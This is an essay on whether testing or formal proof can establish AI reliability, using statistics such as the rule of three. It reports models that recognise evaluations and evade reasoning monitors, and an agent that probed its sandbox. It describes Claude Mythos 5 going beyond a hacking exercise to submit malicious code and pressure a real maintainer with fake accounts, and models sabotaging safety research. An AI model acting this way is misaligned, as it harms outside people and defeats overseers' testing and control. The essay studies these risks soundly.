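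For example, suppose that engineers are 90% sure, before any tests, that a program has no fault that matters. If it does have one, its failure rate could be anything. After *n* tests without a failure, the most pessimistic assumption is a rate of about 1/*n*, since a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would make the next run less likely to fail. The chance that the next run fails is then at most about 0.04/*n*. Getting that chance down to one in a billion takes the engineers about 40 million tests without a failure, whereas someone who began with all rates equally plausible would need about a billion.

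The 90% figure also means that the program has at most a 10% chance of ever failing, however long it stays in use. No number of clean tests could establish this alone. A proof is one of the few things that can justify such a figure, and the other 10% covers doubts about the trusted base. Anyone claiming much more than 90% has to account for the faults that people have found around proved software.

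### Easy questions asked many times

These calculations assume that tests are independent and resemble real use. Neither assumption holds well for AI systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a good measurement of the first, independence. It contains 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one recent AI model had got wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Four people tried one question from each family, and 91% of their answers were right.

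Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. They also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure of consistency, the five best models averaged 86%. Modest differences between models on single tries became large differences in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on consistency, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

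If Astra's 16 answers had been independent, it would have got them all right only about 70% of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Asking the same question again therefore reveals little about other questions. Each model gave 3,264 answers. By the rule of three, a perfect record on that many independent tests would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.09%. But if only the 544 questions count as separate tests, that upper bound rises to 0.55%.

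A small change to a question, however, made it almost a new test. Among the 12 best models, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others. A developer who has confirmed that a model handles one version of a task can't assume it will handle a slightly different one.

The results also support Butler and Finelli's doubts about redundancy. On one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Several of these models voting on the answer would often have been wrong together.

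Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had defeated earlier models, so the failure rates they report are higher than those in everyday use. They also found that human judgement is a poor guide to which questions models will get wrong. Questions that all four people answered correctly were no easier for the models than questions that one of the four got wrong.

### Users who look for failures

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the average failure rate, but only for inputs like the ones tested. Engineers testing a grade of steel can sample from the same production that builders will buy, but AI developers have to guess what people will ask for next year, and some of those people will be trying to make the system fail.

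A developer could run three million random prompts without a failure and correctly conclude that fewer than one in a million gets past a model's safeguards. That low rate offers little protection once somebody finds such a prompt, known as a jailbreak, and posts it online. Software can also search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

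Developers can make their tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour from simulations based on the company's internal coding traffic. After release, OpenAI also monitors every external session in which Astra uses tools. Both methods help against failures that occur by chance, and monitoring may also catch some attacks in progress, but neither provides a failure rate for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

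### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a steel bar, an AI model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in its sandbox had worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the organisation's research, despite AISI's countermeasures.

Models seem to be getting better at recognizing when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

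Some of the most detailed measurements followed an accident in July 2026, when AISI set several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

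Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this run from just before the attack, using software that imitated the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. A test that only asks a model about right and wrong can therefore be badly misleading.

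Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Little: it raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results |
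| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | It often ran out of room to continue, and mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results |
| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | 1%, 0.3% and 0% | They suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | It mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back |

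The two scores of 0% have different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether Opus 5.5 is better aligned than Mythos 5 or only better at spotting a test. A model that believes its target is fake may also attack more readily than it would in real life, which distorts results in the other direction. Running more scenarios doesn't remove either distortion. Even without them, no failures in 100 independent scenarios would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

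The choice of scenarios matters just as much. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when facing a difficult or impossible task, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's scenarios, Astra did much worse than Sol. Someone relying on only one of these tests would therefore have chosen a different model depending on which test it was.

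A model that tried to avoid detection would be even harder to measure. AISI found no sabotage in three Anthropic models in November 2025, but warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its method might miss.

### Failures that nobody thought to specify

The most important advantage of testing over proof is that it can reveal problems nobody anticipated, as the July incident shows. AISI was measuring hacking skill, not honesty, and Cyber Daily quotes it as admitting that the models' behaviour went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI had not told the models to avoid tricking people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A specification written beforehand might well have left out the same rule, and a proof would then not have covered it. AISI's *Incident Report* explains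 that AISI discovered the problem because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Kelly and colleagues also began with unplanned discoveries, the elementary mistakes that users had posted on social media.

Testing also works on existing systems without rebuilding them, which let Järviniemi and colleagues compare eight commercial models. Nobody can currently prove that any of those models will never attack an outsider, so the only alternative to a flawed measurement was no measurement at all.

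Test results also come in degrees, while a failed search for a proof may reveal nothing about how safe a system is. In April 2026, AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI urged caution because of evaluation awareness and because its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Figures like these can still help a company decide which model to use and how closely to supervise it.

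Developers can now search for rare failures on a scale that was out of reach in 1993. After four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

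This is useful evidence, but the rule of three can't be used to infer a tiny failure rate from it. In most of the records, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, and a search can miss incidents, as an earlier, smaller one missed the fourth case. Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

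### The measurements underneath a proof

Building a system from proved parts still requires this kind of evidence. The proof that the reservoir never overflows assumes that rain adds at most 2 units of water an hour, and the engineers can get that figure only from observation.

Suppose they have 30 years of hourly records, or 262,800 hours, in which the rain never exceeded the limit. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as once in 87,600 hours, or once every ten years. To guarantee a 99% chance of a year without overflow, the engineers needed a limit that the rain exceeds less than about once in 870,000 hours. Confirming this from records alone would take nearly 300 years in which the rain never exceeded the limit. Heavy rain also often comes in storms that last several hours, and climates change, so real records are weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

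The proof therefore has the same statistical problem as testing, but the problem concerns rain, which is much easier to study. The limit on rain is a single number that records from other places and knowledge of the weather can help establish. Rain also doesn't behave differently when somebody measures it. With the guard, engineers don't need to collect new data about overflows whenever they update the neural network.

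Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, turned this into advice for designers of life-critical systems. They recommended designs that are simple enough for formal proofs and whose reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately. The reservoir's design fits this advice if its safety depends on the rain and the gauge rather than on how often a neural network makes mistakes.

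Some assumptions have no meaningful failure rate. For example, the engineers can't use records of past weather to predict whether an attacker will tamper with the gauge. They can only ask skilled people to try tampering with it, fix any weaknesses those people find, and repeat the process.

### Common mistakes and rare catastrophes

A shop's chatbot might sometimes tell customers the wrong opening hours. Each mistake does little harm, so mistakes matter only if they are common, and then a test can measure how often they happen. If the shop checks 1,000 real conversations chosen at random and finds 30 mistakes, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough to decide whether to keep the chatbot. A proof would take more work and would be unlikely to change the decision.

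Suppose an AI agent can make payments for a bank and might, very rarely, send a large sum to a thief. If the agent handles ten million sessions a year and the bank will accept at most a 1% chance of such a loss in any year, the failure rate has to be below one in a billion sessions. Testing for this would take about 3 billion clean sessions, all realistic enough that the agent could not tell them from real work, and would still not cover a thief who was looking for a weakness. The bank would do far better to put every payment through a filter proved to enforce a cap. It should then focus its testing on the proof's assumptions, for example by checking whether any payment can bypass the filter and whether two spellings of a name count as one recipient.

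The hardest cases are rare catastrophes that nobody can define precisely enough for a filter to block, such as an assistant manipulating an official into a disastrous decision. A developer has no judge function for such cases and can't run enough tests to show that they almost never happen. The developer can still limit which decisions the assistant can influence, monitor it in use and, as advocates of threat modelling suggest, ask who might exploit it and how.

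Testing can still show that such a system is unsafe. Järviniemi and colleagues measured a 60% rate of attempted attacks for Mythos 5. At that rate, ten independent scenarios would reveal at least one attempt 99.99% of the time. But if a model attempted no attacks in any of the ten, its true rate could still be as high as 26%.
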